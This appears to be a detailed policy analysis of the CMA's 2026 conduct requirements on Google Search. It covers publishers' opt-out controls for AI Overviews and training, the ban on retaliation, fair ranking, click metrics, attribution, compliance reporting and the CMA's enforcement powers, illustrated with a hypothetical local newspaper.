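- **Promote its AI features.** Google can tell publishers about the benefits of appearing in AI Overviews or Gemini.
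- **Negotiate deals.** Google can reach an agreement with a publisher about how it uses the controls, which would allow Google to pay the *Courier* to remain in AI Overviews.

The last of these needs a limit, because a reward for staying in can resemble a penalty for leaving. A payment is fairly easy to distinguish from a penalty, because a newspaper that refuses it keeps the listing it already had. A higher ranking is harder to distinguish, because Google cannot move one publisher up without moving another down. Paragraph 9 would probably forbid offering a higher ranking, and a second conduct requirement deals with such an offer more directly.

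### How the fair ranking requirement adds to this protection

On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a fair ranking requirement on Google, which comes into force on 17 December 2026. It obliges Google to rank ordinary, unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Under paragraph 4.a, Google must not consider whether a publisher has opted out of its AI search features or of any Google service outside general search. Google also must not consider whether the publisher advertises with it or has another commercial arrangement with it.

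Under the rule about commercial arrangements, Google may pay the *Courier* to use its content in AI, but it cannot reward the newspaper with a better position in UK search results. Some respondents wanted the CMA to mention AI licensing deals and decisions about AI features explicitly. The CMA replied in its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that paragraph 4 already covered them.

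The two requirements overlap, but each reaches cases that the other may miss:

| | Ban on retaliation (paragraph 9 of the publisher order) | Fair ranking requirement |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 3 December 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Conduct it forbids | Trying to prevent publishers from using the controls, or penalising them for it | Taking an opt-out into account in decisions about ranking or presentation |
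| Where it applies | No express limit to the UK | Results shown to people or organisations in the UK |
| Results inside AI features | Not mentioned in the example or the Notes | Expressly covered |
| Permitted type in the Act | Section 20(3)(d), on requiring or incentivising the use of other products | Section 20(3)(a), on discriminatory terms, conditions or policies |

In the UK, the fair ranking rule should be easier to enforce because the CMA would need to show only that Google had taken an opt-out into account, not that it had intended to punish anyone. Neither rule clearly prevents an indirect effect, such as a fall in ranking caused by a change in clicks.

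The fair ranking rule also protects a publisher that refuses training but remains in AI Overviews. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the rule covers organic results inside AI features as well as in the ordinary list, Top Stories and Discover. Google therefore cannot penalise the *Courier* for using Google-Extended by giving it a less prominent link in AI Overviews. The same should apply if the *Courier* withdraws its investigations from grounding but leaves its sports pages in.

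Google can test new search features for up to six months without fully applying the rule that it must treat other companies' services the same as its own. This exemption does not cover the opt-out rule, so Google cannot use a newly launched feature to disadvantage publishers that opt out. The requirement does not apply to small tests on UK users before a formal launch.

Google must also explain its ranking criteria in enough detail for publishers to identify possible discrimination. It must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can respond to, and at least 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers report harm from a change within 30 business days of it taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

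That process would help if many publishers that had opted out fell in the search rankings after the same update. It would help less if only the *Courier* fell, because it does not cover complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. A single newspaper could still take its suspicions directly to the CMA.

The fair ranking rule gives publishers a further safeguard because it has a separate legal basis. If a court rejected the CMA's reading of section 20(3)(d), the ban on retaliation could fall along with the controls. The fair ranking rule would still prevent Google from taking a publisher's refusal into account when ranking results in the UK, provided that Google continued to offer a way to refuse.

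## Information, click data and attribution

A publisher needs to know what the controls cover and what it gains by staying in to use the opt-out well. Paragraphs 6 to 8 of the order deal with that information and with how Google credits publishers in AI answers.

### What Google must explain

Paragraph 6 of the order requires Google to publish "Explanatory Information" about how it uses Search Content to train and ground its generative AI, and about what the controls do. This information must be clear, comprehensible and as user-friendly as possible, and must help publishers decide whether to use the controls.

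Under the CMA's Interpretative Notes, Google should describe the purpose of each control, the content it covers, and its main exceptions and limits. The *Eastmere Courier* should therefore be able to learn from Google's pages that opting out of training does not remove articles already in the search models.

In January the CMA also wanted Google to list every product that each control covered. Google replied that such a list contradicted the CMA's request for a definition that did not depend on product names. The CMA dropped the list so that Google would not have to update it after every minor product change. Publishers may now have to work out from the general definition whether a control covers a particular Google product.

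The Notes give much less guidance on how Google should explain training and grounding. The January draft called for "clear and detailed information", but after Google's objections the final order omits "detailed". A statement that Google uses web pages to improve its models would be clear, but it would hardly help the *Courier* decide whether to opt out. The main protection against vague explanations is therefore the requirement that the information relate to publishers' decisions.

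The BBC, Guardian Media Group and others wanted Google to notify publishers about the controls. Under the Notes, Google should publicise the information, refer publishers to it when they ask, and act on feedback about anything unclear. It doesn't have to contact each publisher, so some may leave their content in Google's AI search features only because they have never heard of the opt-out.

### When Google may withhold information

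Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it "might significantly harm" its legitimate business interests. Google must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* also requires Google to explain these omissions in its regular compliance reports.

Under the Notes, Google cannot withhold information merely because publishers might opt out if they knew it or because it does not disclose the information now. For example, if Google used newspaper archives to train a model to write news summaries, it could not hide this just because newspapers would object, but it could probably keep the model's technical design secret.

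Publishers may not know when Google has left information out, because Google has to report omissions only to the CMA. But the exception applies only to Explanatory Information, so Google cannot use it to withhold the engagement figures that paragraph 7 requires.

### Impressions, clicks and click-through rate

When the CMA consulted in January, Google did not tell publishers how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews. Its terms of service also prohibited them from finding out by scraping, which means using software to copy results pages automatically.

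Paragraph 7 now requires "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement". In the Notes, the CMA expects Google to provide:

- **Impressions:** how often Google displays a publisher's content in an AI search feature, including data on where the feature credits the publisher.
- **Clicks:** how often people follow links from those features to the publisher's site.
- **Click-through rate:** clicks as a percentage of impressions.

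Google must keep these figures separate from those for ordinary search and provide them through a widely accessible platform such as Search Console.

The CMA also expects Google to label visits from AI features so that publishers can recognise them. Publishers can then use their own analytics to see whether those visitors read more articles, view more advertising or buy more subscriptions, and so test Google's claim that AI features send higher-quality clicks.

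Google argued that most publishers could already judge the quality of their traffic, and that having to supply new quality measures would expose its methods while its rivals kept theirs secret. The CMA did not accept that existing information was enough, but it chose labels over a quality score calculated by Google. That seems better, because publishers will trust their own measurements more than Google's, and newspapers and shops value different things in a visitor.

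Suppose that the *Courier* reviews a month of invented figures for two sections of its website:

| | Council news | Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks from AI features | 600 | 50 |
| Click-through rate | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Income per visit from AI features | 8p | 8p |
| Income per visit from ordinary search | 5p | 5p |
| Income from AI features, lost by opting out | £48 | £4 |
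| Extra ordinary visits needed to replace it | 960 | 80 |

The first three rows come from Google's data. The newspaper calculates its income per visit by combining the labels with its own records. Visitors from AI features are worth more to the *Courier* than other visitors from Google, but there are few of them.

If the *Courier* withdrew its council news, it would need extra ordinary visits equal to 2.4% of the impressions it gave up, compared with only 0.8% for its investigations. Withdrawing investigations is also more likely to bring in extra visits, because opting out works best for exclusive stories. The *Courier* might therefore withdraw its investigations and leave its council news in Google's AI search features.

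None of these figures shows how many extra visits the newspaper would gain. The newspaper could test this by withdrawing one directory of its site from Google's AI search features for a few weeks and comparing that directory's ordinary search traffic with that of a similar one. A large publisher would get a clearer answer, because one big story can distort a local newspaper's figures for a month.

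The European Publishers Council and Guardian Media Group asked for data that would let publishers compare how AI features and ordinary search affect their traffic. Others wanted to know which queries triggered AI answers and how often Google crawled their pages for each purpose. The CMA left its list of metrics unchanged because it considered them sufficient for publishers to use the controls. That reasoning is hard to accept for traffic data, because a publisher deciding whether to opt out most needs to know how many clicks it is losing.

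The Notes also do not specify whether Google must break the figures down by page or section, as the example assumes. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes a first version of the reports that listed impressions by page but did not include clicks. Labels would provide some of the missing data, because a publisher's own software can record the page where each visitor arrives.

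Paragraph 7 does not cover Gemini, where the CMA expected competition from other AI assistants to encourage Google to give publishers suitable information. This may be optimistic, because AI assistants compete mainly for users, who have little reason to care what data publishers receive.

### Why the figures may combine AI Overviews and AI Mode

On the metrics, publishers most often asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some said people used the two features differently and that the features sent different amounts of traffic to other sites. With separate figures, a publisher could adapt its content to each feature.

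Google repeated its argument that the two features increasingly worked as one and added that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA removed part of Google's explanation for this volatility from the published decision.

In January, the CMA doubted that separate figures would help publishers do anything differently. It also thought a duty tied to particular features might become outdated as Google changed them. The final Notes therefore allow combined figures.

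Publishers cannot currently opt out of either AI Overviews or AI Mode and stay in the other, so combined figures suit the choice they have. But combined figures can mislead, because the overall click-through rate can change when neither feature's own rate has. Suppose that the *Courier*'s 40,000 impressions for council news were split equally between AI Overviews, with a click-through rate of 2.5%, and AI Mode, with a rate of 0.5%. The combined rate would be 1.5%. If AI Mode's share of impressions then rose to three-quarters, the combined rate would fall to 1%.

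The newspaper might wrongly conclude that its articles had become less attractive. Combined figures also make it harder for publishers to show that they need separate controls. The CMA refused those controls partly because it had seen no evidence that publishers needed them.

### The duty to credit publishers

Paragraph 8.a requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute Search Content clearly and accurately in its AI search features and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google must also take account of users' wider experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources.

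The January draft required content to be "sufficiently attributed". Many publishers found this too weak and asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. In earlier evidence to the CMA, individual publishers had suggested links in the text of the answer, logos, and headlines that stood out more than the AI-generated text.

Google said the new opt-out would add to its existing reasons to credit its sources. It warned that the proposed duty could make Search worse and reduce clicks to publishers. It particularly objected to the draft Notes, under which it would be expected to link to any content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said such a contribution was inherently difficult to determine, and that this expectation might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources.

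The CMA kept the attribution duty because it did not think that the opt-out alone would ensure good attribution as the AI search features changed. But it accepted that "significant contribution" was ambiguous and technically difficult to apply, and removed the phrase. It also declined to prescribe a design, because doing so might have harmed users' experience or hindered innovation.

The final wording is clearer than "sufficiently attributed", but it also gives Google a stronger defence. In January, user experience, design and source diversity appeared only in the draft Notes, as factors the CMA expected to consider, but they are now in the order itself. If the *Courier* complained that its link was too small, Google could argue that a larger one would clutter the answer, and the CMA would have to weigh that argument.

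The order also requires attribution to be clear, but doesn't require it to be prominent. A small icon that opens a list of sources might be a clear way to reach the *Courier*'s report, even if few readers tap it. In January, the CMA recognised that less prominent attribution leads to fewer clicks. It also said it expected to consult Ofcom, which has duties concerning media plurality, when assessing how Google balanced these factors.

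### Explaining attribution and accuracy

Under paragraph 8.b, Google must explain how it meets the attribution duty and how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI search features. The CMA expects Google to say how it chooses which content to credit, how it checks that the credits are accurate, and how it deals with factual errors.

In January the CMA had also wanted Google to publish figures on factual accuracy. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and help people manipulate its systems, without giving publishers anything they could act on.

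The CMA dropped the proposed requirement for Google to publish accuracy figures. It reasoned that Google could suffer unfairly if it alone published them, because nobody could compare its accuracy with that of other services. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

This reasoning is sounder for searchers choosing between AI services than for publishers. The *Courier* does not need figures for ChatGPT to decide whether to accept the risk of Google misquoting it. But an average error rate for all of Google's answers would also be a poor guide to answers based on the newspaper's own reports. Figures for particular subjects or types of site would have been more useful.

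### Why the CMA refused a complaints process

Several publishers wanted a way to make Google correct its mistakes. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked for a quick way to report misleading uses of its content and a rapid correction process. It said checking AI answers manually was impossible at scale.

The CMA considered a special complaints process more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to act on complaints from a substantial fraction of the billions of websites in its index. In January it had also said that AI answers often vary even for the same query, which makes a reported error hard to reproduce and correct.

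Google receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a day worldwide. The CMA accepted that these ratings could not replace a complaints process designed for publishers, who cannot see the data Google collects. The CMA relied instead on publishers' ability to withdraw an affected page.

Withdrawal is an incomplete remedy. Until the page-level control is available, a newspaper may have to withdraw a whole directory because Google misquoted one article. Even withdrawing the article might not help, because Google could repeat the error using another site's page.

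In January the CMA suggested that publishers could give a reason, such as "Not factually correct", when they withdrew a page. This would have given Google useful information without obliging it to investigate each case. The final decision does not require Google to offer this option, and the CMA's objection to the cost of handling complaints does not explain why.

The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires a dispute process for publishers that Google has manually excluded from its search index. A manual exclusion is a specific decision that someone can review, whereas a faulty AI answer may never appear in the same form again. That difference justifies some caution about individual corrections, but it does not justify denying publishers a simple way to report errors. In its summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA says that Google must explain how publishers can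 "flag inaccurate or missing attribution". The Notes refer only to steps for identifying inaccurate attribution, so it is unclear whether Google must provide a reporting tool.

### How easily the CMA could identify a breach

Some failures would be obvious, but most disputes would probably concern the quality of what Google provides:

| Duty | A fairly clear breach | A harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Explain training and grounding (6.a) | Google publishes nothing, or something false | The explanation is accurate but very general |
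| Explain the controls (6.b) | Google leaves out a control or misstates its scope | It omits a limit that only some publishers consider important |
| Provide engagement figures (7) | Google provides no click data | It does not break the data down by page |
| Attribute content (8.a) | An AI feature regularly uses publishers' pages without crediting or linking to them | The links are present but easy to overlook |
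| Explain attribution and accuracy (8.b) | Google does not say how it measures accuracy | It describes its methods only in outline |

Paragraph 7 sets the most precise of these duties. The order does not mention clicks, which appear only in the Notes. But impressions alone show what Google displayed, not how users engaged with it. If, after 3 December, Google still offered only the impressions in its June report, it would therefore probably breach the order itself.

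The attribution duty is the least precise. Google has to take only reasonable steps, so one wrong or missing link would not prove a breach. The CMA would need to find a pattern of errors or show that Google had failed to take a sensible precaution. Publishers would struggle to collect that evidence because they see only a few of the answers Google generates.

Publishers can check Google's click figures by comparing them with the labelled visits in their own records. The two totals will rarely match exactly, partly because some visitors block analytics software, but a large and persistent gap would give the CMA a reason to investigate. Publishers have no similar check on impressions, so to check those figures, the CMA would have to examine Google's own data.

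## What Google has done and what it must report

By 3 December 2026, when most of the order came into force, Google had given publishers a way to opt out of its AI search features and had begun showing them how many clicks those features sent. It offers both tools worldwide, which the order does not require. Publishers can check much of this themselves, but they cannot see whether Google uses withheld pages for training, so the CMA will depend largely on Google's own reports.

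### The new control in Search Console

Google began testing the control with a subset of UK website owners on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the order. The control took effect on 17 June and at first worked only for UK sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. By 31 August Google had extended it to all websites worldwide, according to a Google note in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

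PPC Land reports that in February a senior Google executive described such an opt-out as a huge engineering project. Less than four months later, publishers were testing one. Google may already have done much of the work by February, but the short gap is still a reason to treat its nine-month estimate for the page-level control with some caution.

The control applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and generative AI features in Discover. Owners set it for a "property", which is a site or part of a site that they have registered in Search Console. The help page, Google's *Search generative AI control*, describes three settings:

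- **Include:** Google may link to the property's pages in AI features and ground answers in them. This is the default.
- **Exclude:** Google does neither.
- **Inherit:** the property follows the setting of the larger property that contains it.

Suppose that the *Eastmere Courier* keeps its investigations in a separate folder. It can register that folder as a property and exclude it while leaving the rest of the site in. The control seems to provide the directory-level choice that paragraph 4 requires, because Google's examples include folders, although PPC Land described it as working only on whole domains. If the newspaper files its investigations among its other news, the control helps less, and the *Courier* has to wait for the page-level control in March 2027.

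The *Courier* must also register the right address. A property whose address begins with "https://www." does not cover the same address without "www", so if the newspaper registers the wrong version, pages it meant to withdraw could stay in AI Overviews.

Google says it excludes content within one or two days, although some may take longer because its systems store copies. That is much faster than nosnippet usually was, but still slow for news.

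The help page does not limit the exclusion to searches made in the UK, so an opt-out should also apply to readers abroad, which the order does not require. But the page offers no way to opt out in one country only. A British newspaper that wanted to opt out of AI Overviews in the UK but keep its links in them in the United States would have to opt out in both countries or neither.

Google makes an exception for publishers' choices in other services, such as Google Ads and Merchant Center, through which shops send it product details. A retailer that opts out might still appear in AI features through data it supplied there. This is probably consistent with the order, which covers only content that Google's crawlers collect.

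The control has no effect on training. The help page refers owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit the training of the models that write AI search answers. The CMA expects this arrangement in its Interpretative Notes. But in August PPC Land still described Google-Extended in terms of Gemini and Vertex AI. The CMA wanted Google to replace this kind of product list with a general definition.

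### Click data, two days before the deadline

On 3 June Google also launched its first AI performance reports, which gave impressions by page, country, device and date, but no clicks. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that on 2 November Google still had nothing to announce on further data.

Google announced the changes on 1 December in a blog post, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). It began to show sites around the world their clicks and click-through rates from AI features, according to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026). Google also announced "query groups", which sort the searches behind those figures into topics, and a figure for a site's share of AI impressions. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews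 & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) describes both as still to come.

Google had promised in June to add more metrics over time, so it might have released click data without the order. The timing suggests that the order at least affected when Google released it. Google also went further than the CMA asked by providing query groups, although it says it cannot show individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique.

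Google counts an impression each time it shows a link to a site in an AI feature. If an AI Overview drew on the *Courier*'s report without linking to it, that use would not appear in the newspaper's figures. Publishers therefore cannot use these figures to find the missing credits that paragraph 8 is meant to prevent.

Publishers can filter the figures by page or folder, as Wilson-Beales (2026) explains in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. The *Courier* could therefore compare its council news with its investigations before deciding which to withdraw. But Google has not added the AI figures to the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data, so publishers must read them in Search Console or export them by hand. This is inconvenient for a local newspaper and a bigger problem for a group with dozens of titles.

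Some sites may have no report. When the first reports became available to everyone in September, Search Engine Roundtable suggested that owners who could not see one might have sites with too little data. The order makes no exception for small publishers, and Google may have to justify leaving them out.

### The position on 3 December 2026

| Duty | What Google had in place | What remained uncertain |
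|---|---|---|
| Control over grounding inside Search (3.b and 4) | The Search Console control, for sites and directories | How reliably it works; the page-level control is not due until 3 March 2027 |
| Control over training inside Search (3.b) | Google-Extended, according to Google's help page | Whether Google leaves withheld pages out of training |
| Control over training and grounding outside Search (3.a) | Google-Extended | Whether Google had replaced its list of products with a general definition |
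| Keep controls up to date and respect publishers' choices (5) | A promise to update the list of AI features that the search control covers | Whether Google acquires withheld content from other sources |
| Explain AI uses and controls (6) | A help page on the search control, including its main exceptions | Whether Google explains training and grounding well enough for publishers to decide |
| Provide engagement figures (7) | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates | Whether clicks had reached every eligible site; whether publishers can recognise AI visits in their own analytics |
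| Attribute content (8.a) | More links within answers, previews of websites and labels for readers' subscriptions | How often credits are wrong or missing |
| Explain attribution and accuracy (8.b) | A page on attribution and factuality | Whether it explains how Google measures accuracy |
| Do not penalise publishers for opting out (9) | A statement that the search control is not a ranking signal elsewhere in Search | Whether sites that opt out in fact keep their positions |

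Google can most easily show compliance with the first duty, because any site owner can open Search Console and find the control. Outsiders have only Google's word that it is complying with the rules on training and the ban on getting round an opt-out. Google was much closer to complying on engagement figures on 3 December than a week earlier, but the additions Schwartz lists do not include the labels the CMA expects on visits from AI features.

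Google made some of its changes to attribution before the order existed. In its June announcement, Google said it had added more links within AI answers and had recently let people choose "preferred sources" to see more prominently. Paragraph 8.a calls for steps of this kind. But adding links does not show that they are accurate, and the announcement included no figures on errors. In its guidance, Google refers site owners to the separate page on attribution and factuality for information on how it selects links.

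### What happened to traffic

Google says its AI features send billions of clicks to the web each week. It also says that 50% of sites with daily impressions in those features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

The second claim is weaker than it sounds. If half of these sites do better in AI features, the other half do no better or do worse. The comparison also counts sites rather than clicks, so a small blog counts as much as a national newspaper. Most importantly, AI Overviews may have lowered the rate for Search overall, because readers who stop at the summary do not click on the ordinary links. A site could therefore have a higher rate in AI features and still receive fewer clicks than it would without them.

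Wilson-Beales compared the new figures for a set of websites and found that click-through rates in AI search features were usually lower than each site's overall rate. AI impressions rose on every site between the two periods compared, but click-through rates fell on most. In Discover, AI features accounted for a large share of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller share of their clicks. Wilson-Beales warns that these sites are not a fair sample of the web. The results don't refute Google's claim, but they suggest that publishers should check their own data before relying on it.

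On two of the sites, recent articles had higher click-through rates in AI features than older ones. They also did better in ordinary search on the same sites, so the difference may have little to do with AI, and may not be a reason to keep news in AI Overviews while withdrawing the archive.

The figures also don't show how much traffic a publisher would lose by opting out. Wilson-Beales treats the clicks from AI features as the traffic at risk rather than a forecast of the loss, because some of those readers might have arrived through an ordinary link instead.

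One site measured the effect by opting out. It estimated that AI Overviews and AI Mode had sent it 21% of its clicks, and saw a possible increase in clicks on its regular listings afterwards (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). If the estimate is right, the site's other clicks would have to rise by about 27% to make up for the loss.

A single site is weak evidence, and changes in the news or in Google's rankings can easily distort such an estimate. The share is also well above the 8% of clicks that came from links inside overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, though that figure excluded AI Mode. At 8%, a publisher would need only about 9% more clicks from elsewhere to make up for losing those clicks. The right decision could therefore differ considerably between publishers, which supports giving them accurate figures and a choice.

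News publishers have a further difficulty because an AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box. Wilson-Beales cites July data on UK results for trending news topics that had a Top Stories box, and in a sizeable minority of them the box was inside an AI Overview. Google's help pages do not explain whether the AI report counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, a newspaper might believe that readers were clicking on its citations when they were clicking on Top Stories.

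### Reporting to the CMA

The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued with the order, sets out how Google must report on its compliance. The CMA expected Google, within one month (by early July 2026), to submit a written compliance plan, name a "nominated officer" and explain why that person met the requirements of the role. The notice provides for Google to publish a version of its later reports, but not the plan or the officer's name.

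The nominated officer monitors Google's compliance and submits its reports. In each report, the officer must explain how far they think Google has complied and include supporting data and internal documents, in enough detail for the CMA to verify the assessment. They must also declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. The officer is a named person who is answerable for the report, but Google appoints them, so Google is still assessing its own compliance.

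As a minimum, Google must report on:

- **The controls:** what each one covers, how it works technically, how Google told publishers about it and how many publishers, sites or pages use it.
- **New AI products:** any that Google has developed or released, and how the controls apply to them.
- **Testing:** what Google has done to make sure the controls work as it describes them, for example by deliberately trying to make them fail.
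- **Other sources:** how Google has avoided acquiring withheld content by another route.
- **Penalties:** how it has made sure that publishers do not suffer for opting out.
- **Information and figures:** every version of its explanations, anything it left out as commercially sensitive, and the metrics it provides.
- **Attribution:** its approach in detail, and any changes to it.
- **Complaints:** concerns that publishers and others have raised, how Google investigated them and what it did next.

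The last item gives the *Courier* a reason to complain to Google in writing even though the order creates no complaints process. Google must include a summary of such concerns in its report, so the CMA should learn of a problem that many publishers share.

Google must supply data on how many publishers use the controls, but for attribution it must supply mainly descriptions and copies of published pages. The notice does not specifically require data on how often AI answers credit the wrong site or none. The general duty to provide supporting data may cover this, but Google decides first which data to offer.

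| Period covered | Report due | What it can tell the CMA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 | How Google prepared and what it had in place on the first day |
| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 | How the controls worked in practice, including three months of the page-level control |
| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028, then every year | 3 July 2028, then every year | How use and compliance changed over a full year |

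The January report will cover only one day on which the main duties were in force, so it can show little about whether Google keeps to the rules over time. The July report will be the first to give substantial evidence of that. The January report should still include the first figures on take-up, since UK publishers have had access to the search control since June.

Publishers will get this information later than the CMA. After receiving each report, the CMA expects to send Google a further notice requiring it to publish a summary or a non-confidential version on its website. The CMA will specify in that notice what the public version must contain, but has set no date for sending it. A version without figures on take-up would be of little use for judging the order.

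### Why there was no audit at the start

The CMA saw no convincing case for the independent audit that some publishers wanted at the outset. In its reporting notice, it asks Google to disclose any internal or external audits it has carried out, with their methods and results, but does not require Google to commission any.

An auditor would add little on the duties that publishers can check themselves. They can already see whether the control is in Search Console and whether the reports include clicks. The publishers' case for an auditor is much stronger on training. An auditor with access to Google's systems could sample sites that had opted out through Google-Extended and look for their pages in the data used to fine-tune a model. Google can run the same test and report the result, but publishers who already distrust what Google says would have less reason to accept that result.

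An audit on the first day would also have had limits, because Google changes its models often. An auditor who found no withheld pages in December could not vouch for a model trained in May. A later audit, after Google had trained new models under the order, would be more informative. The officer's first two reports should show whether Google's own tests are good enough, and the CMA can amend the reporting notice at any time by sending Google another one.

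### Measuring whether the order works

The notice specifies measures of use, such as the number of publishers that apply each control and the number of sites or pages they withdraw. Low take-up could mean that publishers are content with AI Overviews, have never heard of the control, or would lose too much by opting out. The CMA sees value even in a control that few publishers use.

The notice does not require Google to report figures on how publishers' traffic or search rankings change after they opt out, although the CMA's case for the order assumed that it would support 0.2% of publishers' revenue. Search Engine Journal reports that the CMA has promised to "actively monitor" the AI search changes Google announced in May. This monitoring should at least show whether new features fall outside the controls.

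Google already holds much of the missing evidence. Search Console records each site's clicks before and after an exclusion, so Google could compare thousands of sites that opted out with similar sites that stayed in. The two groups would still differ, because the publishers that lose most to AI Overviews are probably the most likely to opt out. Comparing excluded and included directories on the same site would reduce that problem. The CMA could request both comparisons in an amended notice, which would give it a better estimate of the opt-out's value than the one it used to justify the order.

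## What the CMA can do if Google breaches the order

The CMA's web page on the order, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), listed no investigation or other enforcement step when the CMA last updated it on 4 August 2026. Enforcement was not yet possible, because Google could not breach the order before its main duties came into force on 3 December. Google's first compliance report is not due until 3 January 2027, so an early case would probably begin with complaints from publishers.

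Suppose that in January 2027 the *Eastmere Courier* uses the control in Search Console to exclude its investigations from AI Overviews. Within a week, Google's ordinary results show only the headlines of those articles, while the newspaper's other articles keep their extracts. The *Courier* is no better off than a publisher that used nosnippet before the order. It emails the CMA, which has invited publishers to comment on their experience of Google's changes.

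### Finding out why the extracts disappeared

The newspaper can show what changed, but the case may depend on why it changed. Under the Interpretative Notes, a worse display breaches paragraph 9 if its purpose is to treat publishers that opt out differently from those that don't. Google might answer that a software fault removed the extracts.

The CMA could respond by pointing to its final decision, which described the rule without mentioning purpose: Google must not display content differently in ordinary results "when the controls are used". It could also argue that a control with this side effect is not "effective", as paragraph 3 requires, whatever Google intended.

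The CMA would be safest if it also investigated under the fair ranking requirement, which forbids Google from taking an opt-out into account when it presents results in the UK. If the software removed the extracts because the pages carried the opt-out setting, Google arguably took the opt-out into account, even if nobody intended the removal.

The CMA can use its investigatory powers under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* to establish what happened. It can require information (section 69), make Google name a senior manager (section 70) and interview people (section 72). It would probably ask for records of changes to Google's display software and any internal messages about publishers that opt out. It can use these powers without first opening a formal investigation. The CMA wrote in its final decision that its "ongoing ability to gather evidence using formal powers"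 would let it act quickly on concerns about compliance.

Section 79 also lets the CMA obtain reports from "skilled persons", meaning outside specialists. A specialist could compare the listings of sites that opted out with those of similar sites that stayed in, and trace the software rule that removed the extracts. The CMA refused to require an independent audit at the start, but it can use this power to obtain something similar once it has a particular concern. The power would be even more useful for a complaint about AI training.

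### Opening a conduct investigation

Under section 26 of the Act, the CMA may open a "conduct investigation" when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This threshold is fairly low because the CMA does not need proof of a breach. The *Courier*'s screenshots from before and after the opt-out might be enough if Google could not explain the difference. Similar evidence from 50 publishers would be much stronger because it would make an isolated fault a less likely explanation.

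The CMA must give Google a notice that identifies the requirement, describes the suspected conduct and sets a period for Google to respond. It must publish this notice as soon as reasonably practicable, which would let other publishers learn of the case and send their own evidence.

Section 30 gives the CMA six months from the day it gives notice of an investigation to state whether it has found a breach and give its reasons. If it opened the investigation on 1 March 2027, it would have to announce its findings by 31 August. Section 104 allows extensions in some circumstances. Six months is short for a competition case, but a newspaper may keep losing readers while it waits.

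The word "may" in section 26 leaves the CMA free not to investigate. It can also close an investigation at any time without deciding whether Google broke the rule, as long as it publishes its reasons. If Google restored the extracts within days and explained the fault convincingly, the CMA would probably not go further.

### The countervailing-benefits defence

Google can also defend conduct that would otherwise breach the order by showing that it does more good than harm. Under section 29 of the Act, the CMA must close the investigation if Google's representations lead it to consider that all of these conditions hold:

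- The conduct benefits users or potential users of general search.
- The benefits outweigh any actual or likely harm to competition resulting from the breach.
- Google could not achieve the benefits without the conduct.
- The conduct is proportionate to achieving them.
- The conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

Google might argue, for example, that removing extracts made the opt-out more reliable, because its AI systems could no longer pick up text prepared for ordinary listings. Publishers count as users of search under the Act's wide definition, so a more reliable opt-out could be a benefit to users.

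The argument would probably fail on the third condition. Google would have to show that it could not keep text out of AI Overviews without also removing the extract. Its help page presents the search control as an alternative to the older tools that removed extracts, and the order assumes that Google can keep text out of AI Overviews and leave the extract in place. If the old method were merely cheaper for Google, the benefit would go to Google rather than its users.

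The second condition is more favourable to Google than it first appears, because it weighs the benefits against harm to competition and does not mention harm to publishers. The loss of extracts in one folder of a local newspaper's website hardly affects competition in search. The CMA based the order on fair dealing and on trust and transparency, so many breaches could hurt publishers but have little effect on competition. The CMA could still consider the *Courier*'s losses when deciding whether the conduct was proportionate, but the Act does not specify how much weight to give them.

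If Google's defence succeeds, the CMA cannot fine Google for that conduct or make an enforcement order about it, just as if the CMA had found no breach.

### Acting before the investigation ends

Once the CMA has opened an investigation, it can make an interim enforcement order under section 32. It can do so only if it considers the order necessary to prevent significant damage to a particular person or category of people, to stop conduct that could make its later action less effective, or to protect the public interest.

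An interim order could require Google to restore the extracts while the CMA investigated. The *Courier* would have to show that its loss was significant, which may be hard when only one folder of articles is affected. The case would be stronger if publishers generally had begun to cancel their opt-outs for fear of losing extracts. The CMA could then argue that delay would damage a category of publishers and make a later order less effective, because publishers who no longer trusted the control might not use it again.

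The CMA must normally let Google comment on a proposed interim order. It can skip this step if the delay would substantially reduce the order's effectiveness, but it must then explain why and consider Google's comments afterwards. The CMA would rarely need to skip it over missing extracts, because Google could restore them as easily after a week of discussion as before it.

An interim order lasts until the CMA finds no breach, accepts a commitment, makes a final order or decides not to make one. It ends earlier if the CMA revokes it or Google's designation ends.

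### Settling the case with a commitment

Google could instead offer a commitment, a binding promise about its future behaviour. Under section 36, the CMA may accept a commitment if complying with it would make investigating that behaviour unnecessary. Google might promise to restore the extracts within seven days and to test every later software update on sites that had opted out.

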